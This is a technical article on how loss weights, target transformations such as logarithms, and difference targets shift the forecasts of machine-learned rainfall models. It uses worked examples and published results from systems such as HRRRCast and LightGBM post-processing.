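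The shift also requires a weight that depends on the outcome. A weight that depends only on the inputs is constant once the inputs are known, so it cancels from the formula. HRRRCast, a machine-learned imitation of the 3 km High-Resolution Rapid Refresh model used in the United States, was trained with weights of this kind. Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting*, trained it on output from three versions of the physical model and gradually gave the older versions less weight. Because the network receives the version as an input, these weights do not change its best forecast for each version. In the same way, a developer could give more weight to days on which a physical model predicts a storm without adding a wet bias.

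### Steps, ramps and caps

Developers have tried many weighting functions, and the next table applies several of them to the example day. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because multiplying all of them by the same number leaves the best forecast unchanged.

| Form of weight | Weights for 0, 10 and 50 mm | Chance of 50 mm under *g* | Best forecast (mm) | Ordinary squared error (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
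| None | 1, 1, 1 | 2% | 1.8 | 54.8 |
| Ramp up to 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 5% | 4.1 | 60.1 |
| Inverse square root of frequency | 1, 3.4, 6.7 | 10% | 7.2 | 84.0 |
| Rain plus 1, capped at 24 | 1, 11, 24 | 21% | 14.5 | 216.4 |
| Hong Kong steps | 1, 10, 30 | 26% | 16.5 | 271.5 |
| Inverse frequency | 1, 11.3, 45 | 33% | 20.0 | 386.0 |
| Rain amount | 0, 10, 50 | 56% | 32.2 | 980.3 |
| 800 for the heaviest outcome | 1, 1, 800 | 94% | 47.2 | 2,112.4 |

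Weights that rise in steps are easy to set but treat nearly equal amounts very differently. In the Hong Kong scheme, 29 mm per hour has a weight of 10 and 30 mm per hour has a weight of 30. Ravuri and colleagues (2021), in *Skillful Precipitation Nowcasting using Deep Generative Models of Radar*, replaced the steps with a ramp, the rain rate plus 1 up to a maximum of 24, to get better results at thresholds between the steps. (Their preprint prints "max" in the formula where the description requires "min".)

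Inverse-frequency weights give every range of outcomes the same total weight. *Mind the Long Tail* (2026), a paper on delays in business processes, describes both these weights and the milder inverse square root as standard choices. For the Hong Kong data, inverse-frequency weighting would give rates of 30 mm per hour or more about 215 times the weight of rates below 0.5 mm per hour, and the square root would give them about 15 times the weight. A nowcasting loss covered by An, Oh and colleagues also bases the weight on the rarity of the observed amount, then divides by the average weight, which keeps the loss at a similar scale without changing what the model should forecast.

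Weighting the squared error by the rain amount removes dry days from training and makes the optimal forecast E[*Y*²]/E[*Y*]. Gneiting shows that dividing the squared error by the square of the forecast gives the same optimum, so a relative error can exaggerate rain as much as an explicit weight does. A simpler weight, 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, builds the forecaster's dilemma into the training loss, because the model is then trained only on days when observed rain exceeded the threshold.

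The theorem also covers other losses. *Improvements to the post-processing of weather forecasts using machine learning* (2026) multiplies the Tweedie deviance by an increasing, piecewise linear weight. Since the mean is the best forecast under the unweighted deviance, the best forecast under the weighted one is again E[*wY*]/E[*w*]. For absolute error with the Hong Kong weights, the best forecast is the median of *g*, which is 10 mm on the example day, compared with 0 without the weights. Shi and colleagues trained on the sum of weighted squared and weighted absolute error. With both errors computed in millimetres, the best forecast under that sum would be 16.3 mm.

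Several recent models use smooth weights that level off. *A Diffusion-Based Framework for High-Resolution Precipitation Forecasting over CONUS* (2025) applies an S-shaped curve to absolute error, partly to keep training numerically stable. Carpenter and colleagues first preferred a weight that kept rising quickly for the most intense rain, but the model then produced unrealistically large rainfall and reflectivity. They replaced it with an S-shaped weight that rises from 1 to 3, starting at about 20 dBZ for reflectivity. They also tried a maximum of 5, but at 18 hours ahead the distribution of forecast reflectivity stayed much closer to the reference with a maximum of 3.

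Carpenter and colleagues note that other published weights go as high as 800. With a weight that large, a model that fits its loss perfectly could forecast close to 50 mm whenever 50 mm is possible, almost regardless of how likely it is (last row of the table).

### Oversampling and unstable training

A developer can show the model heavy-rain cases more often instead of weighting them. Thirty copies of a day have the same effect on the total loss as one copy with a weight of 30. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, confirm that the two methods have the same expected loss and gradient, which training uses to adjust the model. Oversampling therefore produces the same 16.5 mm forecast as weighting, with the same wet bias.

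For rainfall maps the equivalence is only approximate, because developers select whole areas instead of single grid cells. In the British radar data used by Ravuri and colleagues, about 89% of grid cells had no rain and fewer than 0.4% had more than 4 mm per hour. They cut the images into squares of 256 by 256 cells and discarded many of those with little rain. The rainy squares they kept still contain many dry cells, which therefore also appear more often in training. Selection causes a shift when it depends on later rain, but not when it depends only on the radar images the model receives as inputs. Ravuri and colleagues also weighted the loss, so any shift from the sampling adds to the shift from the weights.

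Training runs less smoothly with weighting than with oversampling because each step uses a small random batch of cases. With weighting, a rare case seldom appears but causes a very large update when it does, whereas oversampling makes it appear often, with a normal update each time. An, Ying and Zhu compare the methods on two groups that make up 90% and 10% of the data but should count for 40% and 60% of the loss. Their stability conditions imply that training stays near the better of two solutions at learning rates (step sizes) up to 2 with resampling, but only up to 1/3 with weighting. In their simulation at a learning rate of 0.5, the weighted run started next to the better solution and ended at the worse one.

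Uncapped weights make these pushes even larger. Under squared error, the push from a case is proportional to *w*(*y*)(*x* − *y*), so if the weight is the rain rate plus 1, the push grows roughly with the square of the rain rate. Suppose a radar fault turns a true 50 mm per hour into 500. If the model forecasts almost no rain, the false value pushes it about 98 times as hard as the true one would. Capping the weight at 24 reduces the ratio to 10, and using absolute error as well reduces it to 1. Ravuri and colleagues capped their weights for this reason. They also dropped squared error from one of their comparison models because squared error made the forecasts more sensitive to radar faults.

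Large weights also make the result depend on fewer cases. A common measure of the effective number of cases is (Σ*w*)² ÷ Σ*w*². For a thousand example days, it is about 197 with the Hong Kong steps and 23 with a weight of 800 on the heaviest outcome. In the second case, the twenty days with 50 mm carry nearly all the weight. Oversampling doesn't solve this, since copies of a storm contain no new information.

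*Hybrid Imbalanced Regression Through Unified Data-Level and Algorithm-Level Balancing* (2026) proposes two safeguards. The first scales all weights to between 0 and 1, which limits how much each example can change the model during training but gives the most common outcomes almost no weight. The second adds a penalty proportional to each weight. If the weights are fixed before training, this penalty is the same whatever the model forecasts, so it doesn't affect what the model learns.

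### When weighting changes what the model learns

The theorem applies to a model that can give the best possible forecast for every set of inputs. Real models have limited size, data and training time, so weighting can also influence which patterns they learn.

A decision tree sorts days into groups by yes-or-no questions and gives every day in a group the same forecast. Suppose a tree can ask only one question about 1,000 days, of which 900 are dry, 80 have 10 mm of rain and 20 have 50 mm. Question A picks out exactly the 80 days with 10 mm. Question B picks out 200 days, including 12 of the 20 days with 50 mm and 16 of the 80 days with 10 mm.

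Question A reduces the squared error from 54.8 to 48.9, while question B reduces it only to 53.8, so the tree splits on A. It then forecasts 10 mm on the moderate days and 1.1 mm on all others, including every 50 mm day. With the Hong Kong weights, question B reduces the weighted error by much more than A, so the tree uses B instead. It then forecasts 28.3 mm for a group that contains 12 of the 20 dangerous days and 11.4 mm for all other days.

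This improves discrimination for 50 mm events in a way that no increasing adjustment of the first tree's forecasts could have. The forecast amounts are still far too high, because the weights also shift them upward as usual. Replacing them with the unweighted averages of the two groups, 3.8 and 1.3 mm, would keep the better grouping and reduce the squared error from 256 to 53.8. A tree that could make both splits would need the weights much less.

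A shortage of heavy cases can have a similar effect in a larger model. Developers often add a penalty on large network parameters to prevent overfitting. If a pattern appears on only twenty days, learning it may reduce the loss by less than it adds to the penalty. Giving those days more weight in the loss can make the reduction exceed the added penalty.

Class imbalance also affects the order in which a network learns. In classification, *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022) shows that the common class dominates the early training steps, and the network learns the rare class only after the gradient from the common one has shrunk. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) derives a similar order for strongly unbalanced data. In experiments with deep networks, *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) found that the share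 of rare cases the networks recognised fell to zero before recovering. Weighting gives the rare class more influence from the start of training. Without it, the rare class may remain poorly learned if training stops early or the gradients are noisy.

This evidence only partly applies to rainfall, because squared error already gives large misses a large influence. When the forecast is 1.8 mm, the 50 mm days are 2% of the example days but account for 85% of the squared error. Most pixels are dry, but they don't necessarily contribute most of the loss. They have more influence in models such as HRRRCast that train on the logarithm of rainfall, which compresses large errors. With the logarithm of rain plus 1 as the target, the 50 mm days account for only 39% of the squared error.

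Carpenter and colleagues argue that weighting helps HRRRCast because most of its large domain is usually free of storms. They suggest that a model trained only on areas around active storms may need less weighting. They base this on results from WoFSCast, which differs from HRRRCast in more than its training area, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

If a network has ample data and is flexible enough to learn the mean for every set of inputs, weighting the loss mainly moves its output from E[*Y*] to E[*wY*]/E[*w*] and does little to improve what it learns. Obuchi and Tanaka (2024), in *When resampling/reweighting improves feature learning in imbalanced classification?*, analysed a simplified classifier and found a case in which the best features were learned without resampling or reweighting, whatever the loss. The title of *Response-balanced sampling relocates rather than improves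 accuracy in slope-stability surrogates* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in another field, but that study concerned which new simulations to run and did not test weighted losses.

If a network is flexible enough to memorise its training data, the weights may have no lasting effect. Once every training error is zero, the weighted loss is zero whatever the weights are. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove that a linear model with more parameters than training cases ends up the same with or without weights, if training starts from the same point. This is because each training step moves the parameters by a combination of the training inputs, and only one set of parameters reachable this way fits every case. They show that very wide neural networks behave almost the same way. In experiments with image and text-like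 classification tasks, *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) found that weights had strong effects early in training, but that these later disappeared for most weight ratios up to 256 to 1. A penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect.

Rainfall models are usually far from memorising their data. HRRRCast has about 50 million parameters and was trained on nearly nine years of hourly rainfall maps, just 27 of which contain more than 50 million values. Shi and colleagues also limited memorisation by stopping training when the error on separate validation data stopped improving. In such models, the loss weights still affect the output, including by producing the wet bias.

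A developer worried only about noisy gradients can avoid that bias by including heavy cases *k* times as often in training and multiplying each one's loss by 1/*k*. The expected loss is then the ordinary loss times a constant, so the best forecast stays at 1.8 mm, but more batches contain a storm. This does not help a model that is too small, since the one-question tree would still use question A.

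## Transforming or rescaling the target

A developer can also change the target instead of the loss weights. In the table below, *Y* is the rain, *a* is a positive constant, *g* is an increasing function with inverse *g*⁻¹, and *F* is an existing forecast that the model receives as an input. The loss is squared error, and the developer converts the model's output back to rain after training.

| The model trains on | Best forecast after undoing the change | What else changes |
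|---|---|---|
| *aY* | E[*Y*], as before | Rain's influence in a model that predicts several variables |
| *g*(*Y*), such as a logarithm | *g*⁻¹(E[*g*(*Y*)]) | How much errors count at different amounts |
| *Y* − *F* | E[*Y*], as before | What the network has to learn |

Many systems combine these changes. *SwAIther-Precip* (Assouline, Koch and colleagues, 2026) refines AIFS rainfall forecasts over Switzerland with a network that works on the logarithm of rain, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and adds a correction to the AIFS forecast. Of these three changes, only the logarithm affects what a perfectly trained model would forecast.

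### Multiplying by a constant

If rain is the only output, switching its units from millimetres to centimetres does not improve squared-error forecasts of heavy rain. When rainfall *Y* is multiplied by a constant *a*, the expected squared error E[(*x* − *aY*)²] is smallest at *x* = *a*E[*Y*], and dividing by *a* gives E[*Y*] again.

Most weather models predict many variables with one network and add up their errors. Multiplying the rain target by *a* multiplies rain's squared error by *a*². Suppose ten variables, including rain, contribute equally to the loss. Tripling the rain target makes rain's contribution nine times as large, so rain now accounts for half of the loss. The best forecast of every variable is still its mean, but a network of limited size will fit rain better and the other nine variables worse. Under squared error, a loss weight of 4 on all rain values has the same effect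 as doubling the rain target.

Giving rain more influence in training does not always improve rain forecasts, because the network can also learn something useful from the other variables. *Integrating GNSS-Derived Zenith Wet Delay into a Weather Foundation Model* (2026) tests this with the AI model Aurora, which was trained to forecast six-hour rain together with the delay that water vapour causes in satellite navigation signals, a measure of moisture. A loss weight of 2 on the delay gave the best rain forecasts on every measure except correlation, but with a weight of 10 the rain scores fell to about the baseline or below it.

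The same imbalance can arise between forecast ranges. Fahad and Singh (2026), in *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting*, forecast weekly rain and temperature up to four weeks ahead. Errors in their loss are smaller at longer ranges, so with equal weights the first week would dominate training. They give week 4 twice the weight of week 1 but do not test how much this helps.

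Even for a single target, rescaling by a constant can matter if part of the system is designed for a particular range of values. *Generative climate downscaling enables high-resolution compound risk assessment by preserving multivariate dependencies* (2026) uses a network that compresses and reconstructs maps and is designed for values between 0 and 1. Dividing rainfall by 100 reduced the reconstruction error for amounts below 100 mm but greatly increased it for larger amounts, probably because they fell outside that range.

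The effect of a loss with a built-in threshold also depends on the target's scale. Assouline and colleagues use the Huber loss, which behaves like squared error for small errors and like absolute error for large ones, to limit the influence of a few very wet pixels. They set the threshold at an error of 1. But if targets and forecasts both lie between 0 and 1 after rescaling, no error can exceed 1, so the loss always behaves like squared error.

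### Bending the scale

A logarithm or square root changes the forecast itself. Training on *g*(*Y*) with squared error gives the mean of *g*(*Y*), and undoing the transformation gives *g*⁻¹(E[*g*(*Y*)]), which usually differs from E[*Y*]. On the example day, the square root works out as follows:

E[√*Y*] = 0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 3.16 + 0.02 × 7.07 = 0.394, and 0.394² = 0.16 mm.

The next table adds two other transformations. The last column compares how heavily a small error counts at 50 mm and at 1 mm.

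| Target | Mean of the target | Best forecast (mm) | Ordinary squared error (mm²) | Weight of a small error at 50 mm relative to 1 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Y* | 1.8 | 1.8 | 54.8 | 1 |
| √*Y* | 0.394 | 0.16 | 57.5 | 1/50 |
| log(1 + *Y*) | 0.270 | 0.31 | 57.0 | 1/650 |
| *Y*² | 58 | 7.6 | 88.6 | 2,500 |

Across a thousand such days, the model trained on the logarithm forecasts a total of about 310 mm, although 1,800 mm falls. It also ranks a day certain to bring 1 mm above the example day, with forecasts of 1 mm and 0.31 mm, although only the example day can bring a flood. A model trained on the plain target ranks the example day higher.

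The logarithm lowers the forecast because it flattens out as rain increases. Going from 0 to 10 mm raises log(1 + *y*) by 2.4, while going from 40 to 50 mm raises it by only 0.2. A rare downpour therefore adds much less to the average logarithm than to the average amount. Jensen's inequality states this in general: if *g* flattens out, then E[*g*(*Y*)] ≤ *g*(E[*Y*]). Applying the inverse to both sides gives

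*g*⁻¹(E[*g*(*Y*)]) ≤ E[*Y*].

If *g* gets steeper, as the square does, the inequality reverses and the forecast is too high. The bias is zero when the outcome is certain and largest on the most uncertain days.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TranSUN*, measured this bias on eight artificial distributions whose means they knew. On the one most like rainfall, a skewed distribution with many zeros, training on the logarithm of the target gave forecasts 45% too low, and training on its square gave forecasts 175% too high. Halving the target, which only changes its scale, gave errors below 1% on all eight.

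The constant inside the logarithm also affects the forecast. *Generative climate downscaling* uses (α/100) log(1 + *x*/α), which nearly equals *x*/100 when rain is well below α and compresses larger amounts. On the example day, raising α from 0.1 mm to 1, 10 and 100 mm raises the best forecast from 0.06 mm to 0.31, 0.96 and 1.59 mm. Units therefore matter when a logarithm follows. Taking log(1 + *y*) with rain in metres is the same as setting α to 1,000 mm, which raises the forecast to 1.77 mm, almost the mean.

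### How a transformation acts like a weight

If the forecast *x* is close to the observed amount *y*, then *g*(*x*) − *g*(*y*) is approximately *g*′(*y*)(*x* − *y*), where *g*′ is the slope of *g*. Squaring gives

[*g*(*x*) − *g*(*y*)]² ≈ *g*′(*y*)² (*x* − *y*)².

For small errors, the transformation therefore acts like a weight of *g*′(*y*)². For log(1 + *y*) the slope is 1/(1 + *y*), so the weight is 1/4 at 1 mm and 1/2,601 at 50 mm. An error of 0.1 mm at 50 mm counts about 1/650 as much as the same error at 1 mm, whereas weighted losses for heavy rain make errors at high amounts count more.

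The approximation fails for large errors, which matter most for missed downpours. If the forecast is 1.8 mm and 50 mm falls, the squared error of the logarithm is 8.4, more than nine times the value given by the local weight. Keeping the plain target and applying the weights 1/(1 + *y*)² would give a best forecast of 0.008 mm on the example day, compared with 0.31 mm for the logarithm. The true weight is the square of the logarithm's average slope between the forecast *x* and the outcome *y*. Because this weight depends on the forecast as well as the outcome, Gneiting's theorem on weights does not cover it.

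The square root compresses heavy rain less than the logarithm does, yet it gives a lower forecast, also because of its slope near zero. It is so steep there that forecasting even a trace of rain on a dry day counts as a sizeable error, and nine out of ten days in the example are dry.

Some systems combine a compressing transformation with a weight that favours heavy rain. The best forecast is then *g*⁻¹(E[*w*(*Y*)*g*(*Y*)] ÷ E[*w*(*Y*)]), which on the example day gives:

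| Target | No weights | Ramp up to 3 | Hong Kong steps (up to 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1.8 mm | 4.1 mm | 16.5 mm |
| log(1 + rain) | 0.31 mm | 0.74 mm | 5.4 mm |

With the ramp, the weighted model still forecasts less than half the true mean. HRRRCast combines a log transform with a weight that is also capped at 3, so its weighting is not evidence that its forecasts are too wet overall.

No fixed set of weights cancels the effect of the logarithm on every day. Giving both wet outcomes a weight of 5.5 restores the forecast to 1.8 mm on the example day. On a day with equal chances of 0 and 10 mm, the same weight gives 6.6 mm, although the mean is 5 mm. *PrecipCorrDiff* (2026) describes a system that generates detailed rainfall maps for India. The system uses the logarithm of rainfall, gives heavy rain more weight, and adds a separate penalty for errors in the map's average rainfall.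 This penalty limits the net bias in either direction, but it can't ensure that the forecast amount is right at each place.

### Why developers still compress rainfall

Most of the 2026 systems covered here train on a logarithm or square root despite this low bias, mainly because compressed targets make training more stable. In the earlier example of a radar fault, the false reading of 500 mm per hour pushes the model ten times as hard as the true 50 would under unweighted squared error, but only 1.6 times as hard on log(1 + rain).

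Yu and colleagues show that the benefit of training on the logarithm of the target can outweigh the bias it introduces. On the public CIKM16 dataset, a model trained on the plain target had a normalised root-mean-square error of 0.619. Training on the logarithm gave the same error, which fell to 0.562 after the model's low bias was corrected. In theory the plain target needs no correction, but the network had trouble learning from it. The benefit depends on the type of model. *The When and How of Target Variable Transformations* (2025) found that boosted decision trees, unlike linear methods, were largely insensitive to the shape of the target's distribution.

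A transformation can also even out the spread of the target, so that wet situations don't dominate the loss. If the variance of rain grows as the mean *m* raised to the power *p*, the spread of *g*(*Y*) stays roughly constant when *g*′(*m*) is proportional to *m* raised to the power −*p*/2. The transformation that does this is raising rain to the power 1 − *p*/2, or taking the logarithm if *p* = 2. Hunt's estimate of *p* = 1.18 for five-minute rain gives a power of 0.41, close to a square root. Estimates of 1.57 to 1.85 for daily rain give powers from 0.22 down to 0.08, which behave much more like a logarithm.

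Transforming the target also helps to avoid negative rain, which a model trained with squared error on the plain target can predict. Fahad and Singh train on the square root and square the output, so the result can't be negative. The logarithm doesn't guarantee this, because exp(*z*) − 1 is negative whenever the model's output *z* is. Assouline and colleagues therefore set any remaining negative values to zero. They also cap the output of their first, coarse-grid step at 20 mm in six hours, and before training they cap the most extreme values in each observed map. Unlike a logarithm, a cap can't be undone. If every amount above 20 mm became 20 mm, the mean of the example day would fall to 1.2 mm, and no later correction could recover the difference between a 50 mm day and a 20 mm day.

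A developer can get some of the same benefits without transforming the target. Hunt ends the network with a softplus, a smooth function that keeps the forecast rain positive, and trains with the Tweedie deviance. The derivative of this loss with respect to the forecast *x* is proportional to (*x* − *y*) ÷ *x*ᵖ, where *y* is the observation, so an error counts less when the forecast is high. Training on the logarithm of rain also makes an error count less when the observation is high. Because *x*ᵖ is the same for every possible outcome, dividing by it leaves the mean as the best forecast.

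Transforming an input doesn't cause this problem either. In *High-resolution Calibrated Probabilistic Hourly Precipitation from a Deterministic Forecast*, Hamill (2026) takes the square root of a physical model's rainfall before passing it to a network. The network outputs a full distribution of untransformed rain, so its output doesn't need to be converted back.

### Correcting the low bias

For a square-root target, the missing amount is exactly the variance of the square root, because

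E[*Y*] = (E[√*Y*])² + Var(√*Y*).

On the example day this is 0.16 + 1.64 = 1.8 mm. To use the formula, the developer must estimate the variance for each forecast, for instance with a second output of the network.

For a logarithm, the usual correction converts the forecast back to the original units and multiplies it by a factor. If the logarithm of the outcome follows a bell curve with variance σ², the factor is exp(σ²/2). Duan's smearing estimate avoids that assumption by averaging over past errors. *On the use of case estimate and transactional payment data* (2026), a paper on insurance claims, calculates this estimate on validation data not used in training. For log(1 + rain), the factor *b* is the average of (1 + observed) ÷ (1 + forecast), and a forecast of *x* becomes *b*(1 + *x*) − 1. On the example day, *b* is 2.8 ÷ 1.31 = 2.14, which restores 1.8 mm.

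A single factor works badly when some days are much more uncertain than others. Suppose half of all days are like the example day and the other half are certain to bring 10 mm. The certain days need a factor of 1, so the average factor is 1.57. Applying that average to every day gives 1.1 mm on the example days, which is too low, and 16.3 mm on the certain days, which is too high. The insurance paper mentions separate factors for different groups of claims. A developer of rainfall forecasts could similarly use separate factors by season, forecast range or forecast amount.

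Yu and colleagues train a second output to predict the ratio of the observed value to the uncorrected forecast. On the example day the ratio averages 1.8 ÷ 0.31, or about 5.8, and multiplying the forecast by it restores the mean. Because the predicted ratio depends on the inputs, each kind of day gets its own correction. They add a small constant to the forecast to prevent division by zero. Their results were best with constants between 0.01 and 1 and got worse quickly as the constant approached zero. This could be a problem for rainfall, where many forecasts are almost zero.

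On the CIKM16 test data, the observed values totalled 35% more than the uncorrected log forecasts. The bell-curve correction reduced this gap to 13%, Duan's smearing estimate to 1.8% and the learned ratio to 1.2%. The learned ratio was hardly better than the much simpler smearing estimate, and it slightly worsened the ranking of cases. These data are not from weather forecasting, so the percentages may not carry over to rain.

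Ensembles need no such correction if the developer converts each member back to millimetres before averaging. For the example day, a perfect ensemble of 100 members has 90 at 0, eight at log 11 and two at log 51. These convert to 0, 10 and 50 mm, and their average is 1.8 mm. Averaging the logarithms first and then converting gives 0.31 mm. Fahad and Singh generate 90 members in this way, converting each one before averaging. *RainFlow* (Meignin, Mallet and Viltard, 2026) does the same with log(1 + rain) to estimate current rainfall over France from infrared satellite images. Such systems can compress the target to stabilise training without building in a low bias, although their ensembles may still have other errors.

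Quantiles need no correction either. An increasing function *g* preserves order, so rain is below *q* exactly when *g*(rain) is below *g*(*q*). On the example day, the 95% quantile of log(1 + rain) is log 11, which converts back to 10 mm, and the 99% quantile converts back to 50 mm. Gneiting shows that replacing *x* and *y* in the quantile loss with *g*(*x*) and *g*(*y*) leaves the quantile as the best forecast, so absolute error on a logarithm still gives the median. A developer reserving storage for tomorrow's runoff can therefore take logarithms, provided that the loss is a quantile loss and not squared error.

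### Predicting the difference from an existing forecast

A network can learn the correction to an existing forecast *F* instead of predicting rain directly. If *F* is one of the inputs, the mean of *Y* − *F* is E[*Y*] − *F*, and adding *F* back gives E[*Y*]. The remaining uncertainty is also the same, since subtracting a known number doesn't change the variance.

A network trained to correct an existing forecast starts from that forecast. If it outputs zero before learning anything, it reproduces the forecast, including its storms, whereas a network that predicts rain directly would forecast a dry day. Assouline and colleagues multiply their correction by a learned factor that starts at zero, so training begins from a lightly adjusted AIFS forecast. *CorrectCast* (2026) adds a correction to a finished nowcast without retraining the original model, then sets negative amounts to zero.

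*A Diffusion-Based Framework for High-Resolution Precipitation Forecasting over CONUS* uses two kinds of difference: the change since the last observed rainfall map, and the error of a physical model's forecast. One reason it gives is that differences have a narrower range than rain. Whether they do depends on how good the existing forecast is, because

Var(*Y* − *F*) = Var(*Y*) + Var(*F*) − 2Cov(*Y*, *F*).

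If *F* varies as much as the rain does, the difference between them varies less than the rain only when their correlation is above 0.5. In the Korean comparison, the median correlation with the gauges was slightly above 0.5 for GraphCast and slightly below it for WRF, so for heavy rain the difference can vary either less or more than the rain itself.

Two studies tested difference targets for rain and reached opposite conclusions. In *Bias-targeted deep learning enhances short-range heavy rainfall forecasts*, Tang, Shen and colleagues corrected ECMWF forecasts for the Yangtze River Delta. They compared a network that predicts rain, a network that predicts ECMWF's error, and quantile mapping, which rescales ECMWF's amounts to match observed frequencies. The scores below are for forecasts of 50 mm in a day, made 36 hours ahead, from January to October 2025. The hit rates are calculated from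 the frequency bias and false alarm ratio.

| Method | CSI | Hit rate | False alarm ratio | Frequency bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF forecast | 0.194 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Quantile mapping | 0.195 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Network predicting rain | 0.131 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Network predicting the difference | 0.237 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 1.23 |

The difference network found almost three times as many events as the network predicting rain, but with more false alarms. By these figures, it is the best of the four for users who lose more than about 2.5 times as much from a miss as from a false alarm. Its advantage over the other network is limited to the heaviest rain. At 25 mm its CSI was 0.333, against 0.339 for the network predicting rain, and it forecast 25 mm days 50% too often.

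The target is probably not the only reason for the gain. OneScience's *UnetDif*, an independent reproduction of the method, has separate outputs for dry areas, false alarms, and positive and negative errors of the ECMWF forecast. If the output for negative errors is trained only on places where ECMWF forecast too little rain, it learns the average shortfall there, which is larger than the average error across all places. That would favour heavy rain much as a weight on the outcome does.

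Fahad and Singh, by contrast, tried a difference target for weekly rain and dropped it. It worsened the CRPS in their 2020 validation data, most of all for heavy rain, though they give no figures. They kept differences for temperature because the physical model they start from already forecasts temperature well, with smooth errors. The model's rainfall errors come mainly from putting rain in the wrong place. If it forecasts 50 mm in one cell and the rain falls in the next, the difference is −50 mm in the first cell and +50 mm in the second, which is harder to learn than a single storm. Differences can also be negative, so the square root can't be used. The rejected version therefore presumably omitted it, which may explain some of the deterioration.

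The studies also differ in forecast range. A forecast for tomorrow usually has the storm in roughly the right area, so correcting the rainfall amount is worthwhile. Three or four weeks ahead, the existing rainfall forecast contains much less information about where heavy rain will fall. This would explain the opposite results, but neither study varied forecast range and target separately.

*RainFlow* offers a closer comparison, although it estimates current rain rather than forecasting it. One version generates log(1 + rain) directly, and the other generates the difference between log(1 + rain) and the logarithm of an existing estimate. Subtracting logarithms corrects the existing estimate by a ratio, which avoids the conflict between differences and compression. With well-chosen training settings, the two versions had similar skill over a full test year. With other settings, the direct version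 got much worse while the difference version hardly changed, so the difference target made training more reliable in this test.

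## What weighted training did in rainfall experiments

In each of four recent experiments, a rainfall model trained with extra emphasis on heavy rain scored better on heavy rain than a version trained without that emphasis. The drawbacks are harder to establish, because only one of the four experiments covers hits, false alarms, frequency bias and overall error, and it shows them in graphs without a table of values.

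### Tripling the weight on storms

The best evidence on how strong a weight should be comes from HRRRCast, which Carpenter and colleagues trained with several caps on the weight. Their S-shaped weight rises from 1 to 3 as the observed value goes from about 4 to 10 standard deviations above average, or about 20 to 50 dBZ for reflectivity. They apply the same curve to log-transformed hourly rain and use plain squared error for all other variables, including temperature and wind.

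The tuning runs used a 6 km version of the model. Training the full 3 km model took about a month and a half on eight GPUs, so repeating it for every cap would have been expensive. The runs compared no weighting with caps of 3 and 5:

| | Cap of 3 compared with no weighting | Cap of 5 compared with cap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| FSS for reflectivity (20, 30 and 40 dBZ) | Higher, mainly after the first few hours | Usually lower, especially at the higher thresholds |
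| FSS for hourly rain (0.6, 2.7 and 11.5 mm) | Higher, mainly after the first few hours | Almost the same |
| Distribution of reflectivity 18 hours ahead | More high values | Much further from the reference |

The comparison gives no hit rate, false alarm ratio, frequency bias or root-mean-square error, and FSS is not a substitute for them. If the window is as large as the whole map, FSS depends only on the frequency bias *b* and equals 2*b*/(1 + *b*²). At that window size, a model that forecasts 40 dBZ half as often as it occurs scores 0.8. Doubling the number of forecast cells with 40 dBZ raises the score to 1, regardless of their location. Placement matters more in smaller windows, but some of HRRRCast's gain may still come from forecasting storms more often. The improvement extended to light rain and weak echoes, which supports the claim by Carpenter and colleagues that a moderate weight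 preserves skill on common events.

Gneiting's theorem on weights suggests why a cap of 5 distorted the distribution. HRRRCast is a diffusion model, which turns random noise step by step into one possible forecast. A single run is therefore a random draw from a distribution rather than its mean. In training, the model receives an observed value *Y* blurred by noise and learns to recover it. If *x* is the blurred value, the best answer under a weighted squared error is

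E[*w*(*Y*)*Y* | *x*] ÷ E[*w*(*Y*) | *x*],

which is the mean of *Y* given *x* under the weighted distribution *g*. For a single quantity, a perfectly trained model would therefore draw its forecasts from *g*. On the example day, the earlier ramp up to 3 gives a 5.4% chance of drawing 50 mm instead of 2%, and a similar ramp up to 5 gives 8.1%.

Weights between 1 and *c* can make an event at most *c* times as likely in a diffusion model, and can raise the forecast of a model that predicts the mean to at most *c* times its unweighted value. A perfect diffusion model would need no weights, since its samples would already contain the right number of storms. Weights help only to the extent that the unweighted model produces too few storms, and a cap of 3 seems to have come closer to HRRRCast's shortfall than a cap of 5.

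The finished 3 km HRRRCast model was trained with a cap of 3. Carpenter and colleagues compared its ensemble with HREF, an operational ensemble of physical models, for three-hour rain between late July and early October 2026. HRRRCast had a persistent dry bias, and HREF had a wet bias of similar size. HRRRCast's root-mean-square error was 1.627, against 1.787 for HREF. In FSS tests of single forecasts, HRRRCast's skill for the heaviest rain, at 11.5 mm per hour, fell substantially after the first few hours. These results describe the whole system, including its finer grid and longer training record, so they do not measure the effect of the weight.

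### Counting the extra false alarms

*Improvements to the post-processing of weather forecasts using machine learning* reports the numbers missing from the HRRRCast comparison, except overall error. The study uses LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, to correct three-hour rainfall forecasts from the Japan Meteorological Agency's physical model, the MSM. The forecasts cover 18 sites up to 39 hours ahead. The training observations are from 2019 to 2021, and the test year was 2023.

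One set of trees minimises squared error, and the other minimises the weighted Tweedie deviance. The weights start at 1 for dry cases, increase piecewise linearly between 0 and 20 mm, and never exceed 10. In each pair below, the squared-error model comes first. The last column shows false alarms per observed event, calculated as the frequency bias minus the hit rate.

| Threshold (mm in 3 hours) | CSI | Hit rate | False alarm ratio | Frequency bias | Extra false alarms per extra hit |
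|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.429 / 0.444 | 0.693 / 0.701 | 0.470 / 0.453 | 1.31 / 1.28 | None (fewer false alarms) |
| 5 | 0.306 / 0.332 | 0.394 / 0.521 | 0.423 / 0.523 | 0.68 / 1.09 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.197 / 0.252 | 0.236 / 0.398 | 0.457 / 0.593 | 0.43 / 0.98 | 2.3 |
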